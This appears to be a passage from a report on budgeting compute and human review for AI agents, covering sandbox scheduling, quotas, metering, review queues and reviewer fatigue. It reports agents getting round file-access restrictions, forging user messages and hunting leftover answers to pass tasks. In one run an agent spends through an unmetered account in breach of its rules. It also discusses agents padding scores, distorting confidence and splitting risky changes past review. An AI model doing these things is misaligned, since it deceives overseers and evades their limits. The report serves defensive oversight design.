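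The researchers set no limit on the number of attempts. One run solved its task on the 28th attempt, after the model noticed that all its earlier files began with a wrong byte. Another made 243 attempts with the same wrong byte and stopped only when it reached the time limit. A quota of 20 attempts would have saved most of the computation in the second run, but it would also have stopped the first run before it succeeded.

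### Deciding which jobs may start

Demand from agents comes in bursts, and one job on DSec can request up to 32,000 sandboxes within a short time. For each new sandbox, a central service rules out machines that are faulty or unsuitable, then picks a few of the rest at random and chooses the least loaded of those. If the service always chose the least loaded machine in the cluster, it could send a whole burst of requests to that machine before the load figures were updated.

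The chosen machine makes a final check of its current capacity and rejects the sandbox if it doesn't have enough. The service then tries another machine. This check prevents congestion on the chosen machine but delays the rejected job.

The amount of idle capacity depends on what the check counts. About 90% of DSec's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, because they spend much of their time waiting for the language model's next instruction. Each machine has about 188 processor cores. If every sandbox requested four cores and the platform reserved them all, a machine could hold 47 sandboxes, and most of its cores would be idle.

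DeepSeek instead lets the requests add up to far more than a machine can supply. It has run at least 3,200 containers, a lightweight kind of sandbox, on one machine without instability. The risk is that too many become busy at once. When its own machines pass 80% utilisation, DeepSeek sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines to avoid a queue.

Admission control does not filter out jobs that aren't worth running. An agent that always has another trivial change to test can fill each opening as it appears, so a team also needs quotas.

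### Damage to shared environments

Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel crash can stop all of them. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a crash inside it is much less likely to affect others on the machine. But it needs more memory and starts more slowly than a container. DeepSeek has run 800 microVMs stably on one machine, a quarter of its figure for containers.

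Better engineering can reduce this overhead. In one of DeepSeek's tests, letting microVMs share one copy of their read-only files reduced peak memory use by 40.2%, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

Huang and colleagues describe several cases in which agents damaged the environment they worked in. Some of these agents searched the platform's logs for leftover solutions and tried to forge messages from its users. After DeepSeek restricted access to those files, one agent tried to get around the restriction with a low-level file operation, which corrupted the file system's own records and forced the file system to shut down. This was an attempt at proxy gaming, because success could have let the agent pass the task without solving it, and the shutdown was a side effect.

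Other agents caused damage through ordinary mistakes:

- One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text. The search reached a special system file, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel.
- An agent working on a security task ran its attack commands in its own container instead of on the separate target machine, and crashed its own kernel.
- Another ran a command that prints text without end. The platform saved the output, which grew to tens of gigabytes.

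None of these actions would have helped the agent's score, and DeepSeek's "repercussion" signal should make crashes rarer as training continues. In the meantime, a disk quota can limit runaway output, and separate kernels can keep many crashes from spreading.

Answer-seeking is harder to stop, because an agent blocked from one route still gets the same reward for finding another. DeepSeek responded with rules about which files, internal channels and network addresses the agent may access during each task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these rules solve only part of the problem, and their experiments don't test how often the rules succeed. The incidents show that such damage happens in a working system, but nobody can estimate how often without counts.

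### Protecting urgent work from background load

Some tasks on DSec need quick responses, such as playing a game with a time limit for each move. DeepSeek divides its sandboxes into latency-sensitive and best-effort priority classes, and tested how well two controls protect the latency-sensitive sandboxes from the best-effort ones.

The experiment ran a chess-playing task alongside best-effort work that used between 10% and 50% of a machine's capacity. At 50%, with no controls, each step took 45.2% longer than it did with no background work. The first control was idle priority, which tells the operating system to run best-effort work only when no urgent task needs the processor. Alone, it reduced latency by at most 3.4%. When DeepSeek added a second control, called core scheduling, each step took 17.3% longer at 50% load than it did with no background work.

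A chess move that takes one second on a quiet machine would take 1.45 seconds with uncontrolled background work, at least 1.40 seconds with idle priority alone, and 1.17 seconds with both controls.

Idle priority does so little because it doesn't stop a background task from running on the same core as the chess program. Each core on these machines runs two streams of instructions, called hardware threads, which the operating system treats almost as separate processors. When the chess program occupies one thread, the other counts as free, so the operating system gives it to a background task. But the two threads share the parts of the core that do the calculations, so the background task slows the chess program down even though it never takes over the chess program's thread.

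Core scheduling prevents unrelated background work from running on a core's second thread while an urgent task uses the first. Some delay remains because processors lower their clock speed when many cores are busy, and the cores compete for memory bandwidth and a shared cache. DeepSeek considered this delay tolerable.

Core scheduling can leave capacity idle, because the second thread may have nothing it is allowed to run. The experiment measured the delay to the chess task but not how much background work the machine lost, so an operator would have to measure that loss before deciding whether the protection is worth it.

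These figures measure isolation between workloads and provide no evidence about preventing gaming. Background work slows the chess program equally whether that work is useful or padding. If an agent can label its own jobs as urgent, priority classes would even help it push trivial tests ahead of the engineers' work. The people who run the cluster therefore have to assign the classes.

### An account outside the meter

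In *RSIGym*, a research agent tries to improve another AI system within a fixed budget, usually $500 per run. It spends the money on services such as training, data generation and sandboxes. Each service checks the agent's remaining budget with a central authorisation service before a call and records the cost afterwards. Once the money runs out, the agent can't start any more paid work, and the platform stops any training run in progress.

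The agent can see all of this. Every call reports its cost, and the agent can look up its balance at any time.

If a platform checks an agent's remaining budget before a job but charges for the job afterward, spending can exceed the limit. Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts five evaluation jobs at once, each of which will cost $8. All five could pass the check, because none has been charged yet, and the total would be $40. The platform can prevent this by setting aside each job's estimated cost when it starts and correcting the amount when it ends.

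The researchers paid for the research agent's own inference, the computation that produces its reasoning and actions, through a separate account, so it did not count toward the budget. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used this account to send requests to other models. Fifteen requests succeeded, using about 102,000 tokens that would have cost about six cents at list prices. The requests also broke a rule about which model the agent could use to generate training data.

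The agent's balance stayed the same, so no one could have found the problem from the budget records alone. A separate AI agent that the researchers had set up to monitor each run in real time noticed the activity and reported it. The researchers stopped the run before the monitored agent submitted a system, and they excluded the run from their results. Because the run ended early, there is no way to tell whether the extra requests would have raised the agent's score.

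A quota limits only the resources it measures. If the software team meters the test cluster but not the agents' use of language models, an agent can stay within its quota while its total cost rises. It can also take up more of colleagues' time without exceeding the quota, because no scheduler records that time. Six cents is trivial, but an unmetered account has no built-in limit, and the next agent to find one might spend far more.

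### Whether agents can manage a budget they see

A visible budget lets an agent plan, for example by giving up on a hopeless task early. To do this well, the agent has to know roughly how much more compute the task will need.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five language models could estimate how much more of a resource they would need to finish a task. Each model did a task while the researchers recorded its use of tokens or other resources. The researchers then showed the model its own run up to a certain point and asked for an estimate, repeating this at almost every step. The model could answer with a range or say that success was impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, a set of software repairs and a simulated warehouse.

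In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it. In successful runs, their ranges contained the true figure at most about half the time, and one model's ranges for the search task never did. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

Models that were better at a task weren't always better at forecasting. In the search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges were right less often (23.1% against 36.5%). Lin and colleagues also report a weak correlation of about 0.35, but they give that number for different pairs of measures in different places, so the individual comparisons are easier to interpret.

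Even poor forecasts can save resources. If the researchers had stopped each run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed, they would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The overall success rate would have fallen by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. The model with the largest saving, GPT-5.2 Instant, was also the most likely to predict failure in a run that would have succeeded. Stopping early would have saved almost nothing in the search task, because its runs were already short.

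Training can improve the forecasts, but it adds a reward that the model can game. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to forecast in the puzzle, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. When they used only reinforcement learning, the model either called every task impossible or exploited the reward with badly formatted answers.

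BAGEN doesn't show whether agents change their spending, because the forecasts came after the runs had finished. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this with a programming contest. Each agent gets 20 million credits and 12 problems worth a total of 54 points. It pays credits for the tokens it generates, for hints and for test runs. The rules also allow a charge for time, but the main comparison omitted it because some models' servers respond more slowly than others. At every turn, the agent sees its remaining credits and its score.

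| Budget in credits | Gemini-2.5-pro, average score | GPT-5-Codex, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 million | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 40 million | 13.0 | 4.3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the first column that a tight budget hurts performance, but that once agents have enough credits, their ability limits them. The second column is a reason for caution. GPT-5-Codex scored about a third as much with 40 million credits as with 20 million, although an agent with the larger budget can do everything it could do with the smaller one. The model also scored only 3.7 when hints were free. Its score of 12.0 with 20 million credits may therefore come from a few lucky runs or some other difference in the set-up. Each altered budget had only three runs, so the fall in Gemini's score may be partly chance too. Both models date from 2025.

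GPT-5-Codex had the best single score, 29 compared with Gemini's 19, but Gemini won about 70% of their contests. GPT-5-Codex attempted fewer problems and submitted few wrong answers, while Gemini attempted more and accepted more failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute Gemini's wins to this willingness to spend.

Newer agents in RSIGym also left money unspent. Each of the six models had a combined budget of $2,500 for five runs and spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of it. With the budget doubled to $1,000 a run, results improved in three of four pairs of runs, though only slightly in two of them. In the fourth, the agent spent almost twice as much and did worse. None of these agents reached its limit, so none had to choose between experiments to stay within the quota.

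### Poor budgeting is different from gaming

An agent that underestimates a task and uses up its quota before finishing anything has made a mistake, and further training under the same quota should make it plan better.

An agent can budget its compute perfectly and still game its score. For example, a coding agent might forecast accurately how many machine-hours it will have left each afternoon, stay within its quota, and spend all of those hours rerunning unreliable tests until they pass. Better budgeting could even increase the gaming, because an agent that finishes its real work efficiently has more of its quota left to pad its score.

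Blocking the reruns would reveal the gaming, as before. To test for bad budgeting, the team can give the agent an accurate forecast of what each task will need and see whether the score rises.

### A checklist for the example cluster

These figures fit the cluster of about 42 machines, with five agents and engineers who need 200 machine-hours during an eight-hour working day.

1. Set a quota for each agent. Allow three machines at once during working hours and eight at other times, with a daily maximum of 160 machine-hours. Add limits on disk space, memory and the running time of a single job, and allow eight submissions a day so that the two reviewers receive no more than the 40 changes they can read. Any helpers that an agent launches must share its quota.

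2. Keep a reserve for other users. With the agents on 15 machines during the day, 27 remain for the engineers, which gives them 216 machine-hours. This guarantees each agent only 152 machine-hours a day, eight fewer than its wanted changes need. Agents can recover some of that by borrowing idle machines at low priority, as long as an engineer's job can take the machine back at once.

3. Put the meter outside the agent's control, and include the agent's own use of language models. Set aside the estimated cost when a job starts. Keep passwords and keys for unmetered accounts out of the agent's environment, and compare the metered total with the suppliers' bills every month. Bills will reveal a large leak but not one of six cents, so someone or something also has to check what the agents do.

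4. Decide in advance what happens at the limit. Pause a job where possible instead of deleting its work. DeepSeek can freeze a sandbox, free most of its memory and resume it later. Let a named person grant extra time, and never let an agent raise its own quota. During training, count an unfinished job as a failure, because if the team discards such jobs the agent learns nothing from overrunning.

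5. Test every limit before relying on it. Run a harmless job that tries to exceed each quota and confirm that the scheduler stops it. Then run the agents at full load and measure how long the engineers wait for their own tests.

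## Measuring and allocating human review

The checklist for the test cluster limited each coding agent to eight submissions a day so that the two reviewers would receive no more than 40 changes, the most they can read in a day. A scheduler can enforce that limit but can't ensure that the reviewers read carefully. In an hour, a reviewer can read two or three changes thoroughly or quickly approve thirty.

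Review capacity is the number of items that the available reviewers can check in a given time at a stated level of accuracy. Suppose two reviewers catch 90% of faults when they read 40 changes a day and 50% when they read 80, and that one change in ten has a fault. At the slower pace, they catch an average of 3.6 of the four faults they encounter each day and let 0.4 into the product. At the faster pace, they encounter eight, catch four and let four through. A manager who counts only the faults caught would choose the faster pace, though it lets ten times as many faults into the product each day.

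### How delay grows

Even at the careful pace, the reviewers can't keep up comfortably with 40 changes a day. Changes arrive irregularly and some take much longer to read than others, so a queue forms at busy times even if the reviewers were idle earlier in the day.

The simplest model of this treats the two reviewers as a single server with one queue. Arrivals are random and independent of each other, and reading times vary randomly around their average (both gaps and reading times follow exponential distributions). If λ changes arrive in an average day and the reviewers can read μ, the average time from submission to decision is

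1/(μ − λ) days.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or being read |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/8 of a working day (1 hour) | 4 |
| 36 | 1/4 of a working day (2 hours) | 9 |
| 38 | 1/2 of a working day (4 hours) | 19 |
| 39 | 1 working day | 39 |
| 40 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 32 changes to 38 adds only 19% more work but makes the delay four times as long. Modelling the reviewers as two people who each read one change at a time adds six or seven minutes to each delay. Agents that submit work in bursts would make the delay longer.

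The quota of eight submissions per agent is therefore too high, because it allows 40 arrivals a day and leaves the reviewers no slack. At seven per agent, or 35 a day, the average change would wait a fifth of a working day, a little over an hour and a half.

### When the queue stays short

When reviewers respond to pressure by checking less, the failure is harder to see than a growing queue. If they halve the time they spend on each change, they can read 80 a day, and with 72 arrivals a day the average delay is one eighth of a day. That is the same delay as with 32 arrivals at the careful pace of 40 a day, so a chart of waiting times would look normal while accuracy fell. The team needs separate tests of how well reviewers are checking.

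The most direct test is to plant known faults in ordinary changes and count how many the reviewers find. If the team plants 50 faults over a month and the reviewers catch 45, the measured detection rate is 90%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. If they catch only 30 of 50 a few months later, the fall is too large to attribute to chance. The planted faults have to resemble the agents' real mistakes, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers should know about the tests but not which changes contain planted faults, and somebody has to remove every planted fault before release.

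The same records can show fatigue. If reviewers catch 90% of planted faults in the first two hours of a shift but only 60% in the last two, they can't maintain the 90% rate over 40 changes a day.

Review time per item is easier to measure than accuracy. Two people working eight hours each have 24 minutes for each of 40 changes. If the typical time drops to 12 minutes and the changes are no smaller, the reviewers are probably reading less closely. But better tools can also make reviewers faster, and recorded times can include breaks. The team can therefore use review times to decide where to look more closely, but not to measure accuracy.

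In a repeat review, a second person reads a change without seeing the first person's verdict. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in a sample, the other finds 10, and 8 faults are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of about 80%. The second caught 8 of the first's 12, or about 67%. The estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15 faults, and the reviewers found 14 between them, so they probably missed one. This assumes that they miss faults independently. If both tend to overlook the same difficult faults, the real total is higher and both reviewers are less accurate than they seem.

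### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed field evidence. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which becomes part of the product when it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

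| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

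The amount of commented review per reviewer changed much less than the share of pull requests that received comments. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 39 received a written comment. After the change, there were 310 in place of every 100, and about 65 of them received one. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so each reviewer commented on about 10% more pull requests. He and his colleagues also found that the median reviewer continued to write comments on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A fixed capacity for careful review would produce this pattern, though someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

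The company's target did not include reviewers' attention, which was therefore a hidden resource. But there is little sign that developers padded their output to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Reviewers can run short of time even when most of the extra work is real.

The causes were also largely human. Managers set the target, developers chose how much to use AI, and the company routed work around its reviewers. The study gives no evidence that the tools had learned to use up reviewers' time to raise a training score. Limiting submissions would relieve the reviewers whatever the cause, but changing an agent's reward would do little about an overload caused by people using the agent more.

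### What steady merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it declined by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If only reviewers had been keeping badly broken code out of the product, less review should have led to more emergency reversals. The figures are also consistent with many of the earlier reviews having found nothing important.

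Steady merge and revert rates can't show that people checked with the same care. Reviewers decide what gets merged, so the merge rate stays high if they become more lenient. A change is reverted only after somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change. Suppose 20 changes in every 1,000 break the product at once and another 50 contain a fault that causes trouble only after a year. Automated tests and customer complaints will expose the first group even if nobody reads the code. If reviewers stop catching the second group, the revert rate stays at 2% for a year.

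He and colleagues list similar limits, noting that the rates miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because people chose which changes to write with AI.

Public repositories show a less consistent decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI and counted how many pull requests had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for changes without detectable AI use held at about 80%. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors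 could account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Both studies count formal reviews, so they measure whether a review took place, not its quality.

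### Approval fatigue

People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue and connect it with older research on automation, which describes how people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong and lose skill when they only supervise work they used to do. Reviewers are then least prepared to step in when a difficult case arrives.

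Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human judgements, so if tired people approve poor work, those approvals can become part of the next proxy, and the agent would then learn to produce work that tired people approve.

Proposed remedies include pauses that make a reviewer think before approving, training to recognise fatigue, and rotation. Rotation immediately reduces review capacity. If each of the two reviewers spends one day in five writing code, their capacity falls from 40 changes a day to an average of 32, though they may keep the skills that make their reviews useful.

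The argument is based on studies of many kinds of work and doesn't include a measured rate of fatigue for people who approve agents' actions. In an often-told medical example, a radiologist made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. This example illustrates the danger but doesn't show how accuracy changes between the 50th reading and the 162nd, so teams that want to know when their own reviewers begin to tire have to measure it.

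### How well an agent's confidence sorts its errors

Reviewers can save time if they know which results are likely to be wrong, so an agent that reports high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong needs less supervision than an equally accurate agent whose confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. Each system searched a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence.

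The deployment rule accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. If c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the reviewers' accuracy, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = ca + (1 − c)h.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on R was at least 76%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy on the first half but needed very different amounts of review on the second half.

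| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Answers sent for review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Reliability if reviewers are right 70% of the time | 79.7% | 75.0% |

The third and fifth rows follow from the published figures and the formula. For every 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would send 96 more to a clinician. Its stated confidence was a poorer guide than Sonnet 5's to whether an answer was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would have the higher stated confidence about 60% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Sonnet 5, counting ties as half.

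No clinician reviewed the cases that the rule sent on. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, however many cases they received. By their calculation, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right at least 80% of the time. A system that sends more work to people is affected more by their mistakes, and the extra work may cause more mistakes.

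The percentages also depend on which confidence values a system uses, because the threshold can't split a group of answers with the same stated confidence. Both systems reached a reliability well above the target. Another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a more informative confidence signal, but it needed human review for 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M3, because the nearest available threshold was far stricter than necessary. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

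Stated confidence is useful to the software team only while the agents have no reason to distort it. If escalation lowers an agent's reward, further training may teach it to claim high confidence in everything. If the agent is penalized for using compute, it may instead learn to understate its confidence when sending a change to a reviewer uses less compute than getting it accepted another way.

### Whether checking will remain scarce

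Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human verification will become the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI agents. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long mistakes take to appear. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

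Suppose a code change costs $8 to write and $8 to check, and the cost of writing then falls to $1. A budget of $160 used to buy 10 checked changes and now buys about 18. Even if writing were free, the budget would buy only 20. It would buy 160 unchecked changes at $1 each, so a company has a strong reason to skip the checks, especially if customers or other companies bear the cost of the faults.

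Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of expert reviewers may shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, so if agents take over entry-level jobs, fewer people will gain the experience that reviewers need. Senior experts may also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

The argument is a theoretical model with two main assumptions: people cannot become much faster at checking without becoming less accurate, and cheaper machine checking cannot replace enough of their work. The company that He and colleagues studied fits the first assumption, since commented reviews per reviewer barely changed. But it is a single company, and it was not trying to speed up careful review.

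Automated checking may improve along with the agents, most plausibly where a program can test the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where programs can verify much of the output and errors appear quickly, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it. Even in software, tests can show that renaming a variable breaks nothing, but not whether anyone wanted the new name.

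Some failures also leave evidence that a second system could use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. The study concludes that independent judges reading this unused evidence could catch most of the failures, but it didn't test such judges, and a language model annotated the runs. The sample also contained only failed runs, so it can't show how many false alarms a judge would raise on successful ones.

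Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because similar systems may have the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same faults. A team that wants to replace some human review with automated review therefore still needs some human audits to measure how accurate each system is and how much their errors overlap.

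### Sending people fewer decisions

If reviewers tire, sending them more work can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026) showed this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

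The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews, with a capacity of C, was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays there. Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never escalates them or because a tired reviewer approves them.

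| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating one more action may let the reviewer catch a dangerous one, but it also moves every later action one place back in the queue, where the reviewer is more tired. Suppose an extra action has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by that point in the queue. Reviewing it prevents 0.06 dangerous actions on average. If 20 dangerous actions are behind it, all in the range where reliability is falling, and the delay makes each two percentage points more likely to get through, then 0.4 more get through on average. The team would do better to let the extra action run without review.

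This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan states. If the reviewer were equally reliable all day, escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. The assumed curve also overstates how reliable reviewers are at the start, because people make mistakes even when they are fresh. Turan tested no people and suggests that a study of real reviewers would provide the first measured fatigue curve for this kind of work.

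The labels are also open to dispute. Three language-model personas, used as stand-ins for human reviewers, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. A "pragmatic" persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while a "cautious" one labelled only 45 safe. A reviewer's measured accuracy therefore depends on whose judgement is treated as correct.

The formula also applies to other ways of using the same reviewer. If the guard escalated everything but put all 83 dangerous actions first, about 37% of them would get through at a capacity of 25, compared with 42% under the best threshold, even though the reviewer would do more work. If the reviewer instead checked the 125 actions over five days, 25 a day, and recovered fully each night, no dangerous actions would get through. In this model, the order and pace of review matter at least as much as the number of escalations. However, a real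 guard can't rank actions perfectly, and few teams can let an agent wait five days.

### Deferring to people with limited capacity

Turan's guard uses one fixed threshold. In research on "learning to defer", a system learns to decide which cases a person should handle. Two methods from this research account for limited human capacity in different ways.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to a team of people who each have a hard workload limit. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each person is to judge it correctly, and can be trained with only one person's decision on each past case. A solver then assigns the cases to minimize expected cost while keeping everyone within their limit. A manager can change the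 limits from day to day without retraining the models.

Considering all the assignments together avoids wasting a versatile reviewer. Suppose two changes each contain a fault, and two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each have time to review one change. The table gives each reviewer's chance of finding each fault.

| | Payment code | Test code |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 80% |
| Ben | 85% | 40% |

If the team gives the payment code to Ana because she is better at it, Ben has to take the test code, and together they find 1.3 faults on average. If they swap, the average rises to 1.65.

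*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a method that assigns cases one at a time to a person or an AI and tracks how many the person has already judged. It models the person's accuracy as rising briefly during a warm-up and then declining along an S-shaped curve. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. FALCON can send an easy case to the AI while the reviewer is fresh, to save the reviewer's attention for a harder case later. Late in a session, it can also send the AI a hard case because the reviewer is too tired to do better.

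During training, FALCON controls human workload with two penalties, much as the method for limiting compute does. One rises when the system defers to humans too often, and the other rises when it defers too rarely.

| | DeCCaF | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | Varies with the person and the case, but not with workload | Varies with workload, but not with the difficulty of the case |
| Limit on human work | A fixed number of cases per person | A range for the average share of cases, enforced during training |
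| Test data | Bank-fraud alerts, with teams of nine simulated analysts | Four sets of images, with simulated people |
| Reported result | Misclassification costs 8.4% lower on average than with other methods | Higher accuracy than earlier methods for the same share of human work |

The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ. Both come from simulated people, so they show that each method can exploit a known pattern of human error, but not that real reviewers follow that pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON also works with simulated people whose fatigue curves it didn't see in training, which would help a team that can only estimate its reviewers' curve.

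DeCCaF suits specialists with different skills and reliable daily limits, while FALCON suits one person who handles a long stream of similar cases. The software team fits partly into both categories because its two reviewers have different strengths and both get tired. Its few dozen cases a day may be too few to train either method well, so a simple ranking would be a more practical start.

### A procedure for the two reviewers

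The team should first measure its review capacity. For a month, it plants about 50 faults in ordinary changes and records how many the reviewers catch at different workloads and times of day. It then decides what accuracy it needs and finds the largest daily load at which reviewers maintain that accuracy. Even if this confirms the figure of 40 changes a day at 90%, the team should repeat the measurement whenever the agents change.

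Next, the team should reserve part of that capacity for random audits and planted faults. The 59 audits a month described earlier take about three places a day, and continuing to plant 50 faults a month takes another two or three. That leaves about 34.5 places for ordinary review. If each of the five agents submits seven changes a day, the total of 35 exceeds this capacity. At six each, the total is 30 and the average delay is 1/(34.5 − 30) of a day, or a little under two hours. The team should also subtract the hours reviewers spend revising the agents' score at regular intervals.

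The team can then rank the remaining changes by the expected benefit of reviewing them. For each change, it multiplies the chance of a serious fault by the harm the fault would cause and by the chance that a reviewer would catch it, then divides by the review time to get the benefit per hour. The figures below are invented and measure harm in hours of repair work.

| Change | Chance of a serious fault | Harm | Chance of catching it | Review time | Hours saved per hour of review |
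|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix to payment code | 4% | 100 hours | 90% | 12 minutes | 18 |
| New login system | 10% | 100 hours | 80% | 1 hour | 8 |
| Renamed variables | 0.5% | 4 hours | 90% | 5 minutes | 0.2 |

The login system change is the riskiest, but the payment fix comes first because it takes little time to check. Reviewing the renamed variables takes more time than it saves, so the team could leave them to automated tests. Reviewers should read the highest-ranked changes before they get tired.

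Rough estimates may be enough to make ranking worthwhile. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), people had limited time to correct datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas. A language model first judged each formula, and reviewers began with the cases where its answer was unreadable or uncertain. Accuracy rose fastest in these first groups. Reviewing an agent's code is harder than correcting a dataset because the agent may adapt to the ranking, for example by learning to split a risky change into several that each look harmless. The estimates should therefore come from audits and past faults, not from the agent, and the random audits must include changes that the ranking would leave unread.

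Finally, the team should slow the agents when the reviewers reach capacity. At 34.5 reviews a day, 17 waiting changes are about half a day's work. Once the queue reaches that length, the scheduler can refuse new submissions until the queue shrinks. The agents can still finish work in progress, but they shouldn't build up a hidden backlog and submit it all at once. The team should also slow the agents if reviewers start missing more planted faults, even when the queue is short. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, so that nobody has to decide under the pressure of a growing queue.

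## Several agents drawing on one resource

When the review queue or the test cluster is nearly full, each new submission delays others, and the agent that submits it bears only part of that delay. An agent that looks harmless when it runs alone can therefore do harm in a group.

### Five agents on a crowded cluster

Suppose five agents share the cluster's 1,000 machine-hours a day and, for simplicity, nobody else needs them. An hour is worth 1 point on an idle cluster. Its value falls steadily as the cluster fills and jobs wait longer, and reaches zero when all 1,000 hours are in use. An agent that uses x hours when total use is X gains

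x(1 − X/1000).

An agent with the cluster to itself does best at 500 hours, where it gains 250 points. This is also the most anyone could get from the cluster, so testing this agent alone would reveal no problem.

With five agents, one more hour brings an agent 1 − X/1000 points, but it also lowers the value of each of the agent's own x hours by a thousandth of a point. The agent stops adding hours when the two effects balance:

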